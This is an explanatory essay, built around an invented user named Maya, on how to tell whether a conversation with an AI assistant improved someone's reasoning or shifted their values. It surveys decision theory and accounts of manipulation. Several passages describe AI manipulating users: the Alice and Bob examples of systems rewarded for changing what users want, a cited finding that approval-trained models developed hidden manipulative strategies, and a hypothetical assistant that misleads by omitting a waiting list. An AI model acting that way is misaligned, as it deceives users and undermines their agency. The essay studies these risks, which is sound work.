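# Telling whether an AI assistant has improved a person's reasoning or changed their values

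## Better reasoning, changed beliefs and changed values

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write software and look up facts, and also to think through decisions about work, family and health. A conversation about a personal decision can leave someone better informed or clearer about their own reasons. It can also change what they care about. Telling these effects apart is a problem for psychology, philosophy and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. It is hard because both effects can lead to the same decision, and they often occur in the same conversation.

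Consider an invented person, Maya. A firm in another city offers her a better job. Her father is frail and may not cope alone, so she means to stay. One evening she talks it over with an AI assistant, and by the end she has decided to go. (Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, open with a close relative of this case, in which the job would take someone away from a partner.) An observer who knew only what Maya intended beforehand and what she decided afterwards could not choose between these four histories:

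- Maya learned a fact. Her father qualifies for a daily visit from a nurse, which she had not known, and with the visits in place she thinks he will manage.
- Maya noticed an inconsistency. She had been telling herself that a child must stay near an ageing parent. A question in one of the assistant's replies reminded her that when her sister moved abroad, she thought her sister had every right to go. She could find no difference between the two cases, and she gave up the idea that staying is a duty.
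- The conversation kept returning to the salary, the title and where the job might lead, with a sentence or two about her father. Maya learned nothing new and corrected no mistake, but her career mattered more to her that evening than it had in the morning.
- Maya asked what she should do. The reply was to take the job, and for her that settled it.

### What changed in Maya

A belief is something a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Understanding is a grasp of how things relate to each other, such as seeing that two of one's own commitments conflict. A person can gain understanding without learning any new facts.

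A value is something a person treats as worth having or doing for its own sake, across many situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) uses this breadth to distinguish values from attitudes and norms. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, while an attitude usually concerns one action or object. If Maya wants to live near her father only to look after him, then the value is his welfare, and living nearby is a means to it.

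People hold many competing values. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory underlies much of the research in this area, a person's values form an ordered system, and the trade-off among competing values guides action. A value priority is the relative weight a person gives one value against others when making a particular judgement. Rahman and colleagues distinguish this from the person's broader hierarchy of values, which tends to change slowly, over years. Priorities respond to context, so a priority can shift for an evening without changing the hierarchy. "Value change" covers both kinds of change, good or bad, and how long a change lasts is a separate question.

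A verdict is a judgement about one case, such as Maya's conclusion that she should go. A skill is something a person can do again without help, such as checking whether their own reasons are consistent.

A person can change their verdict on an act without changing their values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One of the acts was a manager's promotion of a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to move the rating up or down. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts for which the chatbot urged leniency had fallen from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues describe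 this as a change in moral values, but the ratings alone don't show whether the participants' values or beliefs changed. A participant might judge the manager less harshly because family loyalty now matters more to them, or because the chatbot persuaded them that the relative's poor results had some excuse, which would be a change in belief rather than in values.

Maya's verdict changed in all four histories. When she learned about the nurse, one belief changed but her values did not. Without the visits, she would still stay, as she had planned. When she remembered her sister, her understanding changed first, and then she came to give less weight to the duty to stay near a parent, in other people's cases as well as her own. She could instead have decided that her sister ought to have stayed. Either answer would have made her more consistent, so better reasoning explains why she had to change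 one of her views, but not which one. Whether she also gained a skill depends on whether she can run the same check alone next time, which one conversation cannot show.

When the conversation dwelt on salary, only a value priority changed. When she took the assistant's advice, perhaps only her verdict and her beliefs about the quality of the assistant's judgement changed. Deferring like this is not necessarily a bad way to decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) hold that deference is not harmful in itself, and that what matters is whether it leads to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not authentically the person's own, or to actions at odds with their values. Similarly, they hold that someone who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars but has GPS is not worse off in any way they are concerned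 with.

### Enhancement and value change are separate questions

Whether the assistant improved Maya's reasoning and whether it changed her values are independent questions, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Her four histories cover the four possible combinations of answers. "Improved" here means epistemic enhancement, in which her beliefs become more accurate or her reasoning becomes more coherent or more capable.

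| | Values unchanged | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning or beliefs improved** | She learns about the nurse's visits | She notices the inconsistency about her sister, and duty weighs less |
| **No improvement** | She defers to the assistant's advice | The talk of salary makes her career weigh more |

People tend to forget the top right cell. Noticing that two commitments conflict is one of the clearest cases of better reasoning, and often the only way to act on it is to care less about one of them.

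The two top cells are not always easy to tell apart. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats human preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and matters of identity up to values. In one of its examples, someone pursues income to support a family and finds that the extra work undermines family life. That person may rightly drop the goal of earning more and still value family life. Maya's case could be similar. If, on reflection, she had only ever cared that her father was safe, and had wrongly believed that being near him was the only way to ensure it, then the thought about her sister corrected a belief about means, and the case belongs in the top left cell.

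There is experimental evidence for the bottom right cell, with some gaps. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 adults in the United States to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to support the person's thinking without recommending anything or advocating values. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Right after the conversations, participants' reported priorities had moved towards personal concerns such as achievement and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale relative to the readers. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The experiment examined participants' priorities and how the conversations affected their advice. It was not designed to test whether anyone reasoned better, so some participants may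 belong one cell higher. Still, priorities moved in the same direction across three models and many dilemmas, which is hard to explain if about 150 people were each correcting a mistake of their own.

The bottom row also includes cases in which reasoning gets worse. If the assistant made up the nurse's visits, Maya's belief has changed but her values have not, and she is worse informed. Sharma and colleagues give a similar pair of cases about someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead that person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or it might leave the person's factual beliefs unchanged and pressure them into the view that economic needs override the environment.

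### Why a satisfied user is not enough

Developers train assistants partly on human feedback, such as people's judgements of which replies they prefer. A system judged by whether it satisfies its users can do well by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to give. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may earn more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her fast food and approves of how she got there, though she would have been appalled at the start.

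They put numbers on the incentive with another invented user, Bob. At each step an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates an exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further one at +100. If the system's objective is the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time, then constant exposure over *T* steps earns

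−100 + 100(*T* − 1).

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. The arithmetic would be the same if the exposures were piano lessons that Bob dreads at first and comes to love, and then most people would call the influence a kindness. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own model, noting that intuitions about whether the influence is acceptable change with the story even when the mathematics stays the same. So no number of ratings can settle whether the influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran reach the same conclusion about expressed preferences in general, which don't show whether a system respects people's agency or wins their compliance by shaping what they come to want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls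 the bad version "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives become part of the user's preferences and serving the user then looks innocent.

Some evidence suggests that this is more than a thought experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that, in training experiments with the models of the time, optimising for users' approval could produce manipulative strategies to win it, which standard evaluations may fail to detect. In ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. This is a correlation, and it concerns potential rather than proven distortion. It might also reflect a real wish to hand some decisions over. But it does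 mean that we could learn very little from Maya's thumbs-up about which of her four histories took place.

### Ammann's two-sided problem

The assistant could entrench values Maya would later question if, as a natural safeguard, it served only the values she had when she sat down. Carroll and colleagues call this failure "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises for Charlie's initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. In Maya's case, such an assistant would avoid any question about her sister, because the answer might weaken the sense of duty she came in with.

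In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases of value change". She starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. Her conclusion depends most on the second premise. Someone who thinks all outside influence on values is wrong will see a danger only in causing change, while someone who thinks no value change is better or worse than another will see no danger in either causing or preventing it. Ammann judges legitimacy by how far the person directed the process.

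An assistant probably can't avoid influencing people's values and still be useful. Rahman and colleagues told their models to stay neutral, but priorities still changed. Any reply has to mention some considerations before others and give some of them more space. Some products are also meant to influence people. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which would be pointless if they didn't change people at all.

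### Two ways to get it wrong

Anyone who assesses a conversation like Maya's can make two opposite errors.

One mistake is to treat learning as manipulation. The assessor sees that Maya meant to stay but now means to go after talking to the assistant, or that she gives duty less weight in a questionnaire than before, and concludes that the assistant manipulated her. If she was thinking about her sister, that conclusion is wrong. Developers who accept such findings without checking them will build assistants that avoid hard questions, which is the forestalling half of Ammann's problem.

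The other error is to treat a changed value as learning. After the evening of salary talk, Maya may explain her decision fluently, with more considerations than she could have listed the day before, and an assessor may mistake her fluency for insight. But she could be repeating what the assistant said. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the advice people wrote after talking to a model retained words and meaning from their own exchange with it. Maya's own impression of the assistant isn't much protection either, because Teng and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements about as likeable and convincing as one that made neutral conversation.

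An assessor who becomes quicker to suspect manipulation will make the second error less often but the first more often, and one who becomes more trusting will do the reverse. To make both errors less often, an assessor needs evidence about what happened between Maya's two verdicts, starting with whether her beliefs or her values changed.

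## Separating a change of belief from a change of value

Maya's choice depends on how likely she thinks each possible outcome is and how much it matters to her. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. An option's value is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

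Suppose the job is worth 40 to Maya, and her father's not coping would cost her 100. Staying keeps things as they are, which counts as 0. If *p* is the chance that he copes without her, then going is worth

40 − 100(1 − *p*).

In the morning she puts the chance at 50%, so going is worth 40 − 50 = −10, and she plans to stay. If she then hears about the nurse and raises the chance to 70%, going is worth 40 − 30 = +10. If the chance stays at 50% but the loss falls from 100 to 60 because she now cares less about the duty to stay, going is also worth 40 − 30 = +10. She makes the same decision by the same margin whether a belief or a value changed.

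Observing this choice more closely doesn't help, because Maya's desire to go is equally strong in both cases. Further job offers wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. Her expected loss is 30 in both, so she would accept any job worth more than 30 and refuse any worth less.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether she cares less about her father or more about her career. Utility has no natural unit, so valuing the job at 40 and the loss at 60 describes the same preferences as valuing them at 80 and 120. Only the relative weights are meaningful, which is why a value priority is defined as a relative weight.

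### Why choices alone don't reveal what changed

An observer could look for choices that involve her father's health but not the job. Suppose Maya is indifferent to a bet that pays her £100 if he copes and costs her £100 if he doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, she puts the chance that he copes, *p*, at 50%. But if he isn't coping she will need money for carers, and a pound may then be worth twice as much to her. In that case *p* = 2(1 − *p*), so she puts the chance at about 67%.

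This is the problem of state-dependent utility, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed in 1990. If the worth of a prize can depend on which state of the world comes about, a person's choices don't determine her probabilities. In the morning, Maya put the chance that her father would cope at 50%, and going was worth 40 to her if he coped and 40 − 100 = −60 if he didn't. Suppose a second Maya puts the chance at 80%, and her utilities are the first Maya's multiplied by 0.5/0.8 in the state where he copes and by 0.5/0.2 in the state where he doesn't. Going is then worth 25 to her if he copes and −150 if he doesn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 150 = −10, the same as for the first Maya. The multipliers cancel the change in probabilities for every option, including bets, so the two Mayas would never choose differently. This works for any other probabilities too, as long as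 neither state has a probability of zero.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If beliefs and utilities were only a way of summarising choices, there would be nothing to tell apart. But the paper's view seems right for the two Mayas, because the second would be more surprised by a call from the hospital and more distressed by it.

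So far we have assumed that Maya acts rationally on her beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Similarly, a person who acts sensibly on their wants behaves exactly like one who has the opposite wants and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

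Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like these. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. On this measure, some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest available, and the explanation with the perverse person is about as simple as the one with the sensible person. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify each human bias and how strong it is.

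An appendix to their paper applies the same idea to influence. Suppose someone acts one way if an AI system leaves them alone and another way if it influences them. Even if they are fully rational when left alone, there are three possible explanations. In Maya's case, she may now want something different and be pursuing it rationally. She may want what she always wanted, but the conversation has led her to act against it. Or the conversation may have overridden her reasoning and, by coincidence, steered her towards what she now wants. The second explanation is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a change in her values or her beliefs about her father.

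### Which assumptions help, and how safe they are

People often judge each other's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls her opponent Bob's bet when only one holding would beat her hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have that holding. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he does have it. They say that in practice we could find out which is true by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's hand. If we know what she believes, her choice shows what she wants, provided that she acts sensibly on that belief.

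The method depends mainly on that proviso, which is usually that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random errors. But human errors are often systematic, and a method that assumes random errors will misclassify a repeated mistake as a desire. (Carroll and colleagues also rely on an assumed model of how choices express what people want.) The assumption is least safe just after a conversation in which the AI may have flattered the person or worn them down, which is when an assessor of AI influence needs it.

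To infer Maya's probabilities from her bets, the assessor must also assume that the prize is worth the same to her in every state. This assumption is fairly safe for small sums unrelated to her father, but unsafe for anything she might need for his care.

The assessor can instead ask Maya what she believes, assuming her answers are honest and mean what they appear to mean. Strictly, the theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too. But someone who refuses to make that assumption about any report can't say what Maya valued in the morning either, and so has no grounds for suspecting that her values have changed. The practical worry is that Maya may be rationalising, because once she has decided to go, it is comfortable to believe that her father will be fine.

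### New beliefs about means

A final preference is for something a person wants for its own sake. A derived preference is for something they want because of what they think it will lead to. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, call final preferences "fundamental". They explain that in standard rational choice theory, a person's fundamental preferences are over fully described outcomes and stay fixed, while their derived preferences are over actions and change as they learn what the actions are likely to bring about.

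Much apparent value change is derived from a change of belief. Someone who stops eating meat after learning how farms treat animals may have cared about animal suffering all along. If Maya wants to live near her father only for his safety, she would rate living near family as less important on a questionnaire as soon as she heard about the nurse.

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same from person to person, and that economists should explain any change in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, broadly understood. In their best-known example, people who hear more good music often come to want more of it. On their account, these listeners wanted musical appreciation from the start, and practice has made each hour of listening yield more of it. Because the same amount of appreciation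 now takes less time, they consume more of it.

They treat advertising similarly, as changing what consumers believe a product will do for them, whether that belief is "real or fancied". They would presumably say the evening of salary talk persuaded Maya, rightly or wrongly, that the job would bring her more of something she had always wanted, such as standing among her peers. They also doubt that persuasive and informative advertising differ in content, since a plainly stated fact can be very persuasive.

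This is useful as advice to an assessor to look for a new belief or skill that would explain Maya's choice before concluding that her values changed, but it is much weaker as a claim about what happened to her. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they defend it by its fruitfulness. The prices are also unobserved, so anyone determined to keep tastes fixed can always suppose that a price changed. Being able to explain Maya's choice this way is therefore no evidence that her values stayed the same. Even if the explanation were true, it wouldn't clear the assistant, because "fancied" knowledge includes false beliefs that someone else has planted.

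### Changes in what a person attends to

Dietrich and List offer an alternative that allows preferences to change without new information. In their model, preferences depend on which properties of the options are motivationally salient, meaning that they play a part in forming the preference. In one of their examples, someone choosing a cake cares about both sweetness and health, but more about health. If both properties are salient, this person picks a healthy cake that isn't sweet over a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness is salient, the same person picks the sweet one. The "weighing relation", which is the person's ranking of combinations of properties, stays fixed.

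*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) presents a related model, in which an option's utility is the sum of its values on only the salient dimensions. In the morning, two dimensions are salient to Maya, the job itself at 40 and the expected harm to her father at −50, so going is worth −10. She knows that the job carries an impressive title but isn't thinking about it. If the evening's conversation makes the title salient and it is worth 20 to her, going is worth 40 + 20 − 50 = +10. She has learned nothing new, and the value she places on each dimension hasn't changed.

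This kind of change seems distinct from learning. Dietrich and List point out that salience can be lost as well as gained. A poor person who grows rich may stop caring about anything to do with poverty while remembering every fact about it. In *Where do preferences come from?* they add the case of a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he foresees how tempting the wine will be once he is inside. If only new information could change his preferences, he would have no reason to avoid the bar.

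The model's obvious weakness is that an observer free to choose what was salient can explain almost any behaviour. Dietrich and List reply that it becomes testable once someone commits in advance to a hypothesis about, for instance, which situations make which properties salient. For Maya, the hypothesis might be that talk of salary and titles made her career more salient without changing her beliefs. It predicts that a second conversation, with no new facts but as much about her father as about the job, could lead her to choose staying again. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next task, which fits this kind of explanation but doesn't prove it.

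Whether to call this a value change depends on whether we mean Maya's weighing relation or her value priority. Her weighing relation stayed the same, but her career counted for more in her judgement that evening, so her value priority changed.

### Three tests

The simplest test is to ask about probabilities separately from the choice. Before and after the conversation, an interviewer asks Maya how likely it is that her father would cope without her. A rise from 50% to 70% is enough to explain her new choice, while an unchanged 50% suggests another cause. The interviewer should ask the second time before she announces a decision, because afterwards she might adjust her estimate to justify it. The interviewer should also ask about her other relevant beliefs, such as how secure the job is.

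A conditional question goes further because it holds the belief fixed: "Suppose the chance were 50% again. Would you go?" If only her belief changed, going is worth −10 again and she would stay, but if the cost fell to 60, going is still worth +10 and she would go.

It is better to ask for a whole range of chances, and to do so before the conversation as well. Somewhere in the range Maya will switch from staying to going. If the job is worth *b* and her father's not coping costs *c*, she switches where

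*p* = 1 − *b*/*c*.

With the job worth 40 and the cost at 100, the switching point is 60%. News of the nurse raises her estimate of her father's chances above 60% but doesn't move the switching point. If the cost falls to 60 instead, the switching point drops to 33% while her estimate stays at 50%. If the cost stays at 100 and the title adds 20 to the job's value, the switching point drops to 40%. The switching point therefore depends on how she weighs the job against the cost, whatever she currently believes about her father's chances.

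When both change, their contributions can't always be separated exactly. Suppose the chance rises to 60% and the cost falls to 80, so that going is worth 40 − 32 = +8, which is 18 more than in the morning. If we count the change of belief first, it accounts for 10 points and the change of value for 8, but if we count the change of value first, it accounts for 10 and the change of belief for 8. Two of the 18 points therefore depend on the order of counting, and no test can show which change they belong to.

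The conditional question also controls only the belief it mentions. Perhaps the cost fell from 100 to 60 because Maya used to picture "not coping" as a fall on the stairs and now pictures a few lonely evenings. That is another belief about outcomes, inside what looked like a value. The remedy is to describe the outcome itself, for example that he has one bad fall a year and recovers. The description can never be complete, so a finding of value change always means a change that remained after the assessor had fixed certain beliefs. (The word "coping" may also have changed its meaning for her, in which case the two switching points aren't comparable.)

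The same method would improve the study by Teng and colleagues, in which participants' ratings of the manager's favouritism didn't show whether their beliefs or their values had changed. Participants could rate the act again with the facts stated, including that the relative had no excuse for the poor results. If the chatbot had only persuaded them that there was an excuse, their ratings should return to where they started.

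In a retraction test, Maya learns that her father doesn't qualify for the visits after all, and the interviewer sees whether she goes back to her decision to stay. This avoids asking her to imagine a state of mind she no longer has, but either result can mislead. She may still choose to leave because people often keep relying on information after accepting that it was wrong, or because she has already accepted the new job. She may go back to staying because the correction made her distrust everything else in the conversation, or because it reminded her of her father. A comparison group that hears a correction of some irrelevant detail from the same conversation would help with these last two possibilities. If her father does qualify, an honest researcher can't tell her otherwise, and has to use an invented case or the conditional question instead.

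The four histories from Maya's evening should give different patterns:

| What happened | Her estimate that he copes | "Suppose the chance were 50% again" | What might send her back to staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learned about the nurse | Rises to 70% | She stays | Learning that there are no visits |
| She remembered her sister | Still 50% | She goes | Noticing a real difference between the two cases |
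| The talk dwelt on salary | Still 50% | She goes | Perhaps a reminder about her father |
| She took the assistant's advice | Perhaps still 50% | She goes | Learning that the advice was unreliable |

In the last row, Maya merely defers, but her answer to the conditional question looks like that of someone whose values changed. She has acquired a belief that going is the better choice, and it is debatable whether acquiring such a belief counts as a change of belief or a change of value.

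### If values are a kind of belief

The distinction between belief and value owes much to David Hume, who held that a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. Even then, he wrote, "it is not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment" (quoted by Dietrich and List). Hume's opponents think that valuing something is the same as believing that it is good. If they are right, every change of value is a change of belief, and the tests above may seem to rely on a difference that doesn't exist.

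In "Desire as Belief" (1988), David Lewis attacked a precise form of the opposing view, on which the strength of a person's desire for something equals their confidence that it would be good. In a simplified version of his argument, going is either good or bad, and Maya is 50% confident that she will go and 50% confident that going would be good. The two are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. A reliable friend then rules out the combination in which she stays and going would have been bad. Going would be good in two of the three equally likely combinations that remain, so on this view her desire to go should be 2/3. If she then learns that she will go, two combinations remain and going is good in one of them, so her desire should be 1/2. But in the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of going is already calculated on the supposition that she goes,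 so learning that she will go can't change it, and her desire would have to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

Huw Price replied the following year that the view needs only a small repair. The desire should equal her confidence that going would be good *if she goes*. That confidence is 1/2 both before and after she learns what she will do, so the contradiction disappears. Others have defended the view by using a different decision theory, or by letting the content of "good" depend on the person's state of mind. Lewis's argument refutes one simple way of equating desire with belief, but leaves open whether valuing is some kind of believing.

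Whether values are beliefs matters less to an assessor than one might expect. If they are, the assessor has to distinguish beliefs about what will happen from beliefs about what is worth caring about. The conditional question still holds the first kind fixed and reveals changes in the second. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can also be read either way, as a bare disposition to prefer some combinations of properties or as a set of judgements about which are better, and the model works the same under both readings. The difference is in how the assessor judges a change after finding it. If there are truths about what matters, Maya may have been mistaken about her duty, and remembering her sister may have made her beliefs more accurate as well as more consistent. To credit the assistant with the gain in accuracy, an assessor would have to know what her duty was, which none of these tests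 can show.

Another difficulty comes from words that both describe and evaluate, which philosophers call thick terms. In the morning Maya thinks that leaving would be neglect, but by the evening she doesn't. Calling it neglect condemns it, but also implies facts, such as that someone depends on her and would go without adequate care. She could change her mind because the nurse's visits changed those facts, or because she thought of her sister, even if the facts stayed the same.

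An assessor can try to separate the facts from the evaluation in "neglect" by describing the arrangements in plain terms (a nurse each morning, a neighbour with a key, nobody there at night) and asking Maya whether it would be wrong to leave him with them. The description needs to cover only this one case, in terms Maya would have accepted as accurate both in the morning and in the evening. It can do this even if some philosophers are right that no neutral description captures what "neglect" covers in general, because only someone who shares the concern behind the word can tell which new cases fall under it. If Maya accepts the description both times but her judgement differs, the remaining change is evaluative. If she can't settle on a description without asking whether the care is "adequate", the assessor should record the case as mixed.

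## Judging a value change by how it came about

Suppose the tests show that Maya now gives less weight to the duty to stay near her father. Looking at the new value won't settle whether that change is acceptable. In the morning she might have called the new weighting callous, and by the evening she might call the old one needlessly strict. Her values are also the standards she judges the change by, so it is unclear whether her earlier or later opinion should count.

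Ammann avoids this difficulty by judging the process instead of the result. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins, and so can a value change that is for the worse. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed several standards for judging the process, most of which also apply to changes of belief and verdict. The standards mostly match on hypnosis and on fair argument, but differ on much of what lies between.

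### Persuasion and manipulation

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their rational faculties, for instance by giving them reasons. Explaining to someone how exercise protects the heart is an example. They consider rational persuasion generally unproblematic because it respects the person as a competent reasoner.

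They note an exception for decisions, such as choosing a career or becoming a parent, that teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they want. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that persuading someone about such a decision, even with good reasons, can intrude on their right to learn for themselves who they will become. If moving away would change Maya in this way, the objection could apply even to a completely fair conversation. It seems weaker when the person has asked for help, as she had.

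People usually contrast rational persuasion with manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing a person's deliberation means producing behaviour without any input from it, as many people imagine subliminal advertising does. This is too strict a test for manipulation because it excludes guilt trips, which are a standard example. A guilt trip works only if the target thinks about what they owe someone.

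Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit this account well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die, and a patient may not notice that the wording made a difference. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think hiddenness matters because people who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account. In their example, friends who openly parade martinis in front of a person who shouldn't drink are tempting that person but not manipulating them. Friends who secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating them, even though the person would agree that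 staying sober is the better decision.

Nagging and peer pressure are the obvious counterexamples, since both are hard to miss. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that a target who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. They may be right about the word "manipulation", but an assessor asking whether a change in Maya was acceptable would still have to count open pressure against it.

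Their account also requires that someone meant the influence to be hidden. Nobody intended the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured, so it wouldn't count as manipulation even if participants never noticed it. Gabriel and colleagues do allow for unintended manipulation, for example when a developer trains a system on a badly chosen objective or designs it to keep people engaged. Michael Klenk's account is between these two. He thinks manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence shows the target any reasons. A developer who trains an assistant to win users' approval, without checking how it wins that approval, would plausibly fit his description.

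Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond beliefs. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account and grants that it explains many standard cases, but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that people can nag or sulk until they get their way without tricking anyone. Defenders also disagree about who decides what counts as falling short. Noggle originally said the influencer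 does, but an AI assistant may have no view, so an assessor would probably need an objective standard.

Pressure accounts count nagging and sulking as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The pressure is too weak to be coercion, but it isn't rational persuasion either. Pressure accounts don't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, because he doesn't need to pressure him. Most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

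In a more recent theory, from 2025, Noggle tries to unite the two by arguing that trickery and pressure both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether pressure works this way. If it does, a Maya worn down by pressure would take the job while still thinking she should stay, so the pressure would have changed her choice without changing her values.

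### Selected facts and emotional appeals

True statements can mislead. Suppose an assistant tells Maya that her father qualifies for a daily visit from a nurse and that most patients in the scheme stay out of hospital. Both statements are true, but the assistant doesn't mention the nine-month waiting list, so Maya concludes that he will have a nurse by the time she moves.

This looks like rational persuasion because Maya received reasons and weighed them, but she relied on the false belief that the visits would start in time. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that giving people false reasons counts as rational persuasion, since those people deliberate on what only appear to be reasons. The same doubt applies here. The reply falls short on an objective trickery account because it produced a false belief, but there is nothing wrong with it on pressure accounts. On the hidden-influence account, the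 answer depends on whether anyone left out the waiting list on purpose.

The evening of salary talk is harder to judge, because Maya may not have formed any false belief. The only part of the trickery account that seems to apply is its ideal for attention. But how much attention her salary deserved depends on how much her career matters compared with her father, and her view of that is what changed. An assessor who says the conversation dwelt too long on salary has already taken a position on how the two compare. The assessor could avoid this by using Maya's own priorities from that morning, but that standard would also count against any conversation that gave her good reason to revise them.

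Any reply also has to select what to say and how to present it. Some defenders of "nudges" (subtle changes to how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better) argue that because some presentation is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door, making him late for the interview. The man isn't excused just because passengers were bound to bump into each other. The analogy is convincing for developers who tilt an assistant's replies on purpose, but it tells us less about a tilt that nobody chose, which may be more common.

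Defining manipulation as every influence other than facts and argument seems too broad, because the definition would cover emotional appeals that few people consider manipulative. Examples are a graphic film about texting while driving that tells viewers nothing new, and asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. The question that reminded Maya of her sister may have worked in a similar way, by bringing back how she felt when her sister left. That feeling helped her notice the inconsistency.

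A trickery account can allow this, because it rules out only emotions that don't suit the situation. But suppose a reply had asked Maya to picture her father alone on a winter evening. Doing so might help her see something she had been avoiding, or it might make her feel more guilt than the situation warrants. To tell which, the assessor has to judge how much guilt is warranted, which raises the same problem as with attention.

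These difficulties have led some philosophers to stop looking for a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is better to identify what about an influence prompts the accusation of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In Maya's case, an assessor could record what the assistant's replies left out, whether she could have noticed, and whether the assistant pressed her after she had answered. People who disagree about what counts as manipulation could still agree on that record.

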